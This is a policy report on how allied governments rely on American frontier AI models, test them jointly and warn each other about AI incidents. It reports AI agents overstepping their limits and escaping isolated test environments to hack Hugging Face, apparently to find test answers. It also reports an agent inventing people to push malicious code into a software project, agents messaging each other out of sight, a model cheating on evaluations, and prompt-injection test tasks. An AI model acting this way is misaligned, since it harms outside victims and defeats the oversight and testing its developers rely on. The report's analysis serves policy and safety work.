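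Commercial contracts offer little protection. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services, but a lawsuit takes months and Anthropic had about 90 minutes. An analysis from the University of Surrey therefore recommends that Britain negotiate guarantees of access directly with other governments. These might require two days' notice and an automatic exemption for hospitals. American officials could still break such a guarantee in an emergency, but they would at least have to consider the allies before sending the letter.

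### Sovereign models

Some allies want to build their own "sovereign" models, which a foreign government could not switch off. In Britain, a group of companies that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for what they call the country's first fully sovereign frontier model. The European Commission proposed measures to expand European computing capacity and support AI tools developed in Europe. After the American order, European politicians renewed their calls to support France's Mistral. RUSI, which describes the British and European plans, argues that the cut-off added to the pressure for independence. But work on both plans must have begun before the order, since they appeared at about the same time as it did.

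Building a model that matches the American ones would be very difficult because it takes enormous computing power and skilled researchers, whom American companies can pay more. The University of Surrey recommends that a mid-sized country invest in what it can afford, especially in training people. A sovereign British model would also probably run on American-designed chips, so Britain could still depend on the United States, which has restricted exports of advanced chips for years.

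More modestly, allies could keep a model that is good enough for essential work when the best one is unavailable. A hospital that normally uses Fable 5 to summarise patient records could keep a weaker model on its own computers, just as it keeps a generator for power cuts. This would prevent an American order from stopping the hospital's daily work, and it would cost far less than a national frontier model. It would not help much with finding the most obscure software flaws, where the strongest models have the biggest advantage.

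Several of the best models for this purpose are Chinese. Anyone can download an open model such as Alibaba's Qwen, and its maker can't switch off a copy that runs on someone else's computers. Singapore has built part of its national AI programme on Qwen, and RUSI warns that American restrictions could push more countries to do the same. The order, which Washington justified partly by fear of Chinese intelligence, could then give Chinese developers more users in countries friendly to the United States.

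## Can allies agree which models need scrutiny and rely on each other's tests?

The allies still use different rules to decide which models to examine, and none has publicly promised to accept another's test results. They have made more progress on how to test models, mainly through joint exercises that showed how easily the same model can produce different results.

For one country to rely on another's test, the two need:

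- a common trigger, so that they examine the same models
- legal access to the model, before release if possible
- comparable tests
- a secure way to exchange the results
- an agreed response when a model does badly

A gap in any of these can make the rest useless. A British finding that a new model could break into hospital networks wouldn't help Canada much if British officials couldn't share it, or if Canada had no power to act on it.

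### What triggers scrutiny

The EU and California use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide whether it needs scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (simple calculations such as additions or multiplications). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and meet stricter duties, including testing. The developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than the threshold implies, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers risky enough. In 2026 the EU postponed parts of the Act by 16 months, but according to Tanner and colleagues, the delay applies to the separate obligations for high-risk AI.

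California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later training such as fine-tuning. A developer that trains a model above the threshold must publish a report on it before release. If the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The law does not require developers to give government testers access before release. Although it is only a state law, it matters to allies because several leading developers are headquartered in California.

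The US government measures what a model can do. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), requires a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The process is voluntary for developers, who may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may help officials choose those partners.

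Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan appear to have no computing threshold in law. Canada's proposed AI act lapsed in January 2025, and Australia decided that December to rely mainly on existing laws. Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but it lets the government only investigate and advise companies, not fine them. The AI institutes in all four countries mostly test what developers agree to show them and models that anyone can download. In August 2026, the Five Eyes security ministers discussed which characteristics should prompt scrutiny but did not agree on any.

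### One model under each set of rules

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those it uses for each token, a short piece of text. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. About two of these produce the model's prediction, and about four work out how to adjust the weights afterwards. The total is:

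6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations

| Rules | Trigger | What happens to this model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | It is at 4.8 times the threshold, so the stricter duties apply unless the developer successfully contests them |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | It is at 48% of the threshold, so the duties for frontier models do not apply |
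| Executive Order 14409 | A classified level of hacking ability | Nobody can tell from its size; the developer can ask the government |
| Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan | No computing threshold | An institute may test it if the developer agrees |

Fine-tuning can change which laws apply to a model. If the company used another 6 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning, the total would reach 1.08 × 10²⁶ and the model would fall under California's law too.

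Meta's Llama 3.1, a real model of about this size, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024). It was among the most capable open models at its release in July 2024, but it is far behind the best models of late 2026. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that no longer need much attention.

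The computing power used to train a model can also understate its risk. A small model can learn a lot from a larger one's answers with far less training, and a model can solve harder problems if its user lets it work for longer. The amount of training reveals little about a model's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a count of training operations would hardly distinguish them, although Mythos 5 helps with hacking much more readily.

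Still, a company can estimate how much computing power training will take before it starts, and a regulator can check the calculation without handling a dangerous model. Testing a model's abilities requires a working model and skilled testers, who find only what they look for. The American process covers hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen might never qualify. Allies could sensibly use computing power to decide which models to look at first, then test those for several dangerous abilities to decide which need more scrutiny.

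### The secret American threshold

The White House finalised the voluntary framework at the beginning of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but did not plan to publish it. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), which also said it was unclear whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

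The government has good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker could learn which abilities the NSA fears most. But the government could publish a general description of the threshold and the rules for choosing partners without revealing the questions.

The NSA could also show the tests to the other Five Eyes agencies through the channels it uses to share intelligence, and may already have done so. France, Germany, Italy and Japan would have no such right to see them, so even a generous American policy could leave most of the G7 without access.

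The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. It also recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would help allies. For example, a British official would have more reason to believe an American result if a second team had checked it, though that team would also be American.

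The order does not mention allies. It creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, but gives allied governments no say in which flaws the clearinghouse tackles first.

### Who is allowed to test

Among these governments, the EU has the clearest legal right to inspect a general-purpose model. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it and, since August 2026, can fine a developer that refuses, but it still needs experts who can use that access.

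The American and British institutes rely on agreements with AI companies. According to Tanner and colleagues, the US centre, which is part of NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and already had them with Anthropic and OpenAI. They add that it is unclear whether the centre's tests will connect to the NSA's process or run separately. In *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, Hale (2026) reported that Meta had still not signed up to US government review in late June.

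Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025). That year, the two countries' institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and they published the results in November. They have since helped OpenAI and Anthropic find weaknesses in their safeguards. UK AISI attributes this partly to the companies giving testers non-public tools and details of how the safeguards work.

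In July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking, UK AISI reported. They needed no permission because Kimi's weights are public, but access to closed models can be delayed. Two months later, the White House asked American developers to make Britain wait for new models, though the request was short-lived.

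### The network of institutes

Most of the wider cooperation happens in a network founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. New Zealand is not a member, and Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from DSIT, the British technology ministry. The new name describes the work better, since members compare testing methods and do not decide which models are safe. It also drops "safety", as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes.

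Members of the network don't all want the same thing from it. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US centre promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for rigorous measurement. That need not make its science worse, but another government might wonder whether a proposed standard is the best one or the one that suits American companies.

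The network published a first list of agreed practices in February 2026 and, in July, a fuller guide that no institute has to follow. The guide covers how to choose tests, keep settings comparable, get the best performance out of a model and record what happened, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Why the same model gets different results

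The network has run three joint exercises. In November 2024, its members compared methods on the largest version of Llama 3.1, according to NIST's account at the time. The second exercise began in February 2025 and covered several languages, and *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) reports on it. The third covered AI agents, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The United States did not take part in that exercise, though the testers used software from the US centre.

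Singapore led the half of the third exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two AI agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests that required the agent to read a file or web page containing a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In a third group, the agent could cause harm by accident, for example by posting a message that contained a password.

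The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. An agent could fail without doing anything dangerous, either by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. A minister who saw only the pass rate could easily think an agent was malicious when it was just unable to do the task.

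Conversely, when the Canadian team tested the models in Farsi, the agents were sometimes harder to trick with hidden instructions than in English. The team thinks this was because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. A good result for a weak model may therefore be of little use to another country in judging the next version.

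Human judgement caused more differences. The testers disagreed about whether an agent should send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. They also tried two AI models as judges, whose verdicts differed from the human judges' in about 23% and 28% of cases. In one task, the AI judges rated a request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. Even the human figures vary within the report. The Canadian team gives the larger model's pass rate in English as 57%, while the French team gives it as 60%.

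Britain led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. Teams from Britain, Australia and the EU gave two open models 119 practice challenges from two public collections, usually with ten attempts at each. The choice of collection affected the success rate more than anything else the teams varied. Removing one tool, rewording the instructions or doubling the amount of text the models could process made little difference.

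The results depended heavily on chance. In the easier collection, the two models solved 49% and 57% of the challenges on some attempts but not on others. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt. An institute that reports the average success rate will write 30%. Another might count the challenge as solved if any of ten independent attempts works, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The second figure may be more relevant to security, because an attacker usually needs only one success, but comparing it with the first would be badly misleading.

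Some failures came from faults in the tests. The instructions for one challenge gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which ruined four of the ten attempts. The testers found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. A more capable model might have worked around the faults, but they probably made these models look weaker than they were.

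The report also misstates one of its own findings. Its detailed analysis shows that raising the "temperature", which makes a model's answers more random, hurt Model E and barely affected Model F. The conclusions swap the two models, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the error. Readers could catch it only because the teams published the analysis. If the teams had exchanged just the conclusions, as governments might do with a classified test, the error could have spread to every recipient.

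These exercises used models that are now old, so the scores are of little use for judging current ones. The methodological problems remain and may be getting worse. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*, the independent evaluator METR reported in June 2026 that one OpenAI model cheated so much that METR could not measure its abilities reliably.

### What Britain found when it tested Mythos 5

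In July 2026 UK AISI tested seven models on a hacking challenge in a practice network, with 122 runs in total. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

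Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. Their behaviour is some of the clearest evidence so far that a capable model may deceive without being told to in order to finish a task. The evidence came from an allied institute rather than the developer or the US government.

The rate of about 8% (10 of 122 runs) does not measure how likely Mythos 5 is to do this for an ordinary customer, because the testers had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also led an agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, though agents misbehaved in other runs too. If the Canadian institute had run the same challenge without internet access, it would have seen no attacks on outsiders, and the two institutes' different results would both have been accurate.

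The institute stopped the runs within an hour of the alarm. It now plans to monitor tests live, require a reason for any internet access, and have METR review the incident. Allies that want to rely on each other's tests will need to agree on precautions like these, because a badly contained test in one country can harm people in another.

### The UK-Canada partnership

Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026, building on agreements from 2024 and 2025. The partnership again commits their institutes to work together, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work.

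| Area | What the governments say they will do | What they will only explore or identify |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Work together on interoperable standards, so that more organisations recognise and adopt good security practices | Priorities for common international standards |
| Information | Improve arrangements for sharing it, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting"; share lessons on making their societies and economies more resilient | None |
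| Technical work | Hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, new risks, and methods and best practice for testing | Staff exchanges and coordinated tests |

The Five Eyes channels are the most unusual part. Some test results are too dangerous to publish, such as the exact wording that gets a model to produce a working cyberattack. In a July contribution to the network's work, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold such material. Secrecy also keeps tests valid, because a model that has seen the questions during training may appear more capable than it is.

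With a secure channel, the British institute could send Canada the dangerous details along with the score. But Five Eyes channels connect intelligence and security agencies, and the announcement doesn't cover how a report would get from one institute to the other. If the report were shared as intelligence, originator control could stop the Canadian institute from showing it to the developer, which is best able to fix the problem. France and Japan, which belong to the network but not to Five Eyes, would need a separate arrangement.

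The two governments published no budget, deadline or list of models to test. They did not promise to accept each other's test results or to act together on bad ones. Britain also made a pact with Australia on AI security risks in May 2026, so it may end up with several bilateral arrangements that work differently.

### What happens after a bad result

Suppose the British institute finds that the model trained with 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations can break into most hospital networks without human help. The EU could use the AI Act to require safeguards or restrict the model in its market. The US government could negotiate with the developer or cut off foreign users by letter, as it did in June. Britain would mostly have to persuade the company, or persuade the US government to do so.

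No public agreement among these allies settles which response to choose. They could temporarily delay the release while the developer adds safeguards, or give hospitals early access so that they can repair their systems. Agreeing on the options beforehand would save time, even if each government kept the final decision. Without such an agreement, the company might withdraw the model in Europe and release it in Canada on the same day.

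Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that access to a model gives a country no influence over how the developer trains it. They want mid-sized countries to gain that influence by building frontier models together, but they admit that Europe has only about a tenth of America's computing power for AI. For the next few years, most allies will have to influence models that others have built, and trustworthy test results are one of the few ways they can.

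### Common rules or accepted tests?

Under full harmonisation, the allies would adopt the same threshold, tests and consequences. A developer would follow one set of rules and could not avoid them by releasing its model in another allied country. But the EU would have to reopen its law, and the United States would have to make some of its voluntary scheme compulsory, despite the order's ban on using it for licensing. The allies would also have to renegotiate any numerical threshold they agreed as models changed.

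Mutual recognition is a less ambitious option, in which each country keeps its own rules but accepts tests from approved institutes elsewhere. The OECD has done this with chemicals since 1981 under a binding Council Decision. If a laboratory in one member country follows the agreed test guidelines and good laboratory practice, other members must accept its safety data. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical.

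Allies would find it harder to rely on each other's tests of AI models than of chemicals, because a developer can alter a model's safeguards overnight after the test. They would therefore have to accept each result only for one version with particular settings, and treat it as lapsed when the developer made a significant change. Testers would also have to record whether the model had internet access, which filters were on, how many attempts it had and what they counted as a success.

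With rules like these, Britain could test the example model's hacking ability, Canada could test it in French and Farsi, and Japan in Japanese. The EU could use all their results as evidence under the AI Act, even though California's frontier-model law would not apply. This would save scarce experts from repeating one another's work.

Relying on each other's tests could also spread one institute's mistakes to all the allies. If they all relied on one British test with a faulty file name, they would all underestimate the model. Developers might also take their models to whichever institute was easiest to satisfy. Having a second institute repeat a sample of each test, perhaps a tenth of the tasks, would reduce both risks at modest cost.

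Mutual recognition is the better goal for now, because it doesn't require the allies to agree on how much risk to accept. Britain and Canada could begin by repeating each other's tests on an open model such as Kimi K3, since they wouldn't need permission from Washington or a developer.

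## How would allies warn one another about an AI incident?

Allies would probably learn of a serious AI incident from the company responsible, the victim or the news, because no public agreement among them requires one government to warn another. Some laws make AI developers report incidents to a regulator, but these laws cover few cases and mostly let the regulator decide whether to tell anyone abroad. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

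### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD published its definitions in May 2024. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Near misses, which could have led to an incident but didn't, count as hazards.

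Suppose an AI agent at a power company tries to switch off a substation. The event is an incident if homes lose power, but a hazard if an engineer blocks the command in time, because a near miss counts as a hazard.

The OECD also defines a serious incident, such as one that kills someone, and a disaster, which may overwhelm a community's ability to cope. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident in much the same way. Under both definitions, disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible". Engineers can reverse a six-hour blackout, so a regulator might not count it as a serious incident unless it also killed someone or badly damaged property.

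### The agents that escaped in 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment without internet access. Without being told to, they got out and, on 11 and 12 July, broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems and that it had told law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. OpenAI linked the alarm to Hugging Face the next day, notified the company, and went public on 21 July, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). If the agents had moved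 on to a hospital in the meantime, the hospital would not have known whom to call to stop them.

OpenAI could have known about the problem much sooner, because in late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI let the evaluation continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it did not know how significant the earlier observations were. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. A warning in May would have been the most useful one to share, because Hugging Face could still have prepared.

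Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it also told the maker of the software its agents had exploited, and began notifying the owners of other services where the agents had used exposed accounts. OpenAI's July disclosure (OpenAI, 2026), including its later updates, does not list any government among those the company told.

OpenAI did report the case to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an article on a little-known website, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before going public. If that is right, OpenAI probably gave about a day's notice, since it identified its own role only on 20 July.

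In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

### What the OECD collects

The OECD has a standard form for recording such events. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible items from four existing systems and cut them to 29. Only seven are mandatory:

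- a title
- a description
- how the AI system was involved
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- how severe the event was
- what type of harm it caused

The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the name of its developer are all optional, which is reasonable because a victim may not know them. Hugging Face, for example, could not have named OpenAI on 16 July. But a government trying to stop an attack in progress would need those details.

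The form should make it easier to compare a Japanese record with a Canadian one and to notice, for example, that the same kind of failure keeps happening in hospitals. It is much less useful for warning allies quickly, because it specifies what to write down but leaves each country to decide who must report, how soon and what to do next.

The OECD also runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which finds incidents and hazards in news reports. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said in February 2026 that the monthly average had risen from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026).

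Harm from AI probably increased over those years, because far more people were using it. But the count would also rise if newspapers hired more technology reporters, or if editors became more interested in AI stories. It doesn't show whether each use of AI became more dangerous. It also leaves out whatever companies don't disclose, so OpenAI's near misses in May could not appear until somebody published them.

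One event can also produce several entries in the monitor, which has at least three on the Hugging Face case. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) dates from 21 July, and the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) followed a week later. The OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) appeared in August, prompted by news that OpenAI had paused some of its work for two weeks. If the OECD counts all three separately, a pause meant as a precaution has raised the total.

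An AI system writes the summaries and explanations in these entries, and some of them are unreliable. The entry of 21 July treats Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, which is doubtful. The entry from a week later misidentifies the AI system involved as ChatGPT. It also says that the models breached four other platforms, but OpenAI reported that they had used one account on each of four services and that it had seen no evidence of wider effects there. An official could use the monitor for broad trends but should check any single entry before acting on it.

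### Who has to report what

| Rules | Who must report what | To whom, and by when | Can the recipient tell another country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models: serious incidents and possible remedies | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities; "without undue delay" | Yes, under a confidentiality agreement |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems: serious incidents | National authorities; usually within 15 days | Yes, under a confidentiality agreement |
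| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers: "critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The law allows sharing with the federal government but does not mention foreign ones |
| US federal law | No general duty on AI developers; a 2022 law covers cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies | CISA, the US cyber security agency; 72 hours under rules that CISA has to write | CISA can exchange warnings with allied agencies |
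| Britain | No general duty on AI developers; 2018 regulations cover disruption of essential services | The sector's regulator; 72 hours, though a 2025 bill proposed a first notice within 24 | The national cyber agency can share technical warnings |
| Canada | No general duty on AI developers; Bill C-8, introduced in 2025, covers cyber incidents at some federally regulated operators | The Communications Security Establishment; at most 72 hours under the bill | The agency can share with its foreign partners |

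Article 55 applies most directly to frontier models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a reporting template and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for companies not to report. A voluntary EU code of practice for these developers turns "without undue delay" into deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

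Article 73 covers AI systems in sensitive uses, such as recruitment or medical care. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gave August 2026 as its start date. The EU has since postponed obligations for high-risk AI, so the article may have little effect for some time. One aim of the Commission's draft guidance on the article was to align with the OECD's monitor, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

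The American state laws have a much higher threshold for reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In the stolen-weights case, a Californian developer might not have to report the theft until the thieves hurt someone.

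The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face case may have met some of these conditions but doubt it met them all. It is hard to say whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI or just using every available means to finish a task.

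They argue that this is the wrong order, because a report is meant to start an investigation, and a company often can't tell whether a model deceived it until someone investigates. They would rather have a short notice early and the details later. Even when a report is compulsory, the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, so its officials could know before California's. But a state emergency office in either state has no regular reason to call the Canadian government, and according to Arnold and Llerena, some state laws restrict the sharing of what companies report about their internal use of models. The EU is better placed because Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU members share confidential information with countries that have signed a suitable agreement. The United States could therefore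 learn about an accident at an American company from the EU.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In early September, a report revealed that thousands of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website for software developers in May. They had permission to read it but posted about 18,000 messages. A week later, independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, also in May. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a flaw.

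Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, and adds that the company had not reported the German case either. But The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes another spokesperson as saying that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. He may have meant the report on Hugging Face. If Euractiv is right, OpenAI reported the worst case and treated the others as too minor to report, which it can argue because the word "serious" is vague.

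In October the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

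Formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

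The companies have a plausible defence because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models not yet on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that nobody knows how this exemption applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and damages real systems. Küsters thinks in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the reporting rules. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI did have to report it, but that developers may not have to report future cases.

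The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, but once an agent is attacking a stranger's computers, there seems to be little reason to tell the victim's government only if the model was already for sale. OpenAI mainly blames an internal model that it never planned to release. Such models may be more capable and have fewer safeguards than public ones.

### From an American laboratory to a Canadian utility

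Suppose a Californian developer is testing an unreleased agent. On Monday the agent escapes and breaks into a company that maintains control software for power grids. On Wednesday it reaches a large utility in Ontario, changes settings and cuts power to 40,000 homes for six hours. Nobody is hurt. The developer notices something odd on Monday but does not connect it to the blackout until Friday.

| Who tells whom | Status | What it depends on |
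|---|---|---|
| Monday: developer tells a government that the agent has escaped | Merely possible | No harm has happened yet, so this is a near miss |
| Wednesday: utility tells the North American grid's information-sharing centre | Required within an hour of confirming a reportable attack | Whether grid reliability standards cover the affected equipment |
| Wednesday: utility tells Canada's cyber security agency | Customary | Bill C-8 would not make it compulsory for every local utility |
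| Thursday: Canadian agency tells its Five Eyes counterparts | Customary | What it has found and whether the utility objects |
| Friday: developer tells the utility | Customary | OpenAI did this for Hugging Face once it knew |
| Friday: developer tells California | Probably not required | Nobody was hurt, so the agent must have deceived the developer |
| Friday: developer tells the EU | Disputed | The model was unreleased, the harm was outside the EU and the power came back |
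| Friday: developer tells a US federal agency | Merely possible | Any voluntary arrangement it has with the government |
| After that: the agency tells Canada | Merely possible | American discretion |
| After that: agencies warn the public | Customary | Whether a warning would help attackers before a fix is ready |

The fastest compulsory step is the utility's report to the grid centre, which exists because the Canadian and American grids are physically connected. But the utility would see only an intruder changing its settings, so it could report only that. By Wednesday night, Canadian officials would know that someone had attacked the grid and might reasonably suspect Russia or China. Even Hugging Face, which recognised its attacker as an AI agent, took five days to learn whose it was.

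A mistaken accusation could be worse than the blackout. To prevent one, someone has to match the traces in Ontario with the strange activity in California. The Canadian agency could send the traces within hours to its American counterparts, who might recognise them at once if the developer had reported the escape on Monday. Without that report, Canada could still send a good description of the attack to its four Five Eyes partners, but they wouldn't be able to explain it either.

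Even if the developer tells a US agency, Canada may not find out quickly, since the UKUSA Agreement does not oblige the Americans to pass on a company's report. US officials might also withhold the company's name or wait until American utilities had repaired the same software. But they would have strong practical reasons to help, because a fault in a shared grid can spread south.

Recent agreements only partly fill this gap. Britain and Canada promised in October to improve how they share sensitive information, but the United States is not part of that partnership. That same month, the chair of the G7 digital ministers called for a coordinated approach to sharing incident information but did not name anyone to receive it. The United States has announced a channel with China for AI incidents, but neither the G7 nor the Five Eyes has published an equivalent for its own members. The national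 tabletop exercises that ministers discussed in August may not have tested such a channel either.

The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, mainly to settle disputes such as the one over Anthropic's models. The group could agree on who should call whom during an incident, but the proposal rests on a US-EU agreement that does not include Canada, and a working group would not be available to take urgent calls at night.

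### What nuclear accidents can teach

Governments solved a similar problem after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union had told nobody abroad when, two days later, workers at a Swedish power plant detected radioactive contamination and realised it came from somewhere else. By the end of September, governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

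Under the convention, a country whose accident may send dangerous radioactive material across a border must immediately notify the countries at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must report the accident's time, place and type, then send further details as they become available. Each country also names a contact point that is available around the clock. In the Ontario case, a comparable agreement would require the US government to tell Canada on Friday, even if it did not yet know how the agent had escaped.

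The first problem with the comparison to reactor accidents is that a government may not know an AI incident has happened. Governments license and inspect reactors, so they usually learn of a serious accident quickly. If an AI agent escapes, its developer may be the only one that knows, or may not know itself. A treaty that required governments to warn each other would achieve little unless national laws required developers to tell their governments first.

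An escaped agent would also be harder to identify than a radiation leak. Sweden could measure radiation and work out from the wind where it had come from, but an agent looks much like any other hacker. It can also attack a utility in New Zealand as easily as one in Ontario, so the government would have to warn every country that used the vulnerable software. Telling so many people about an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, so the government might have to send the details to a few trusted agencies and give everyone else only advice on how to protect themselves.

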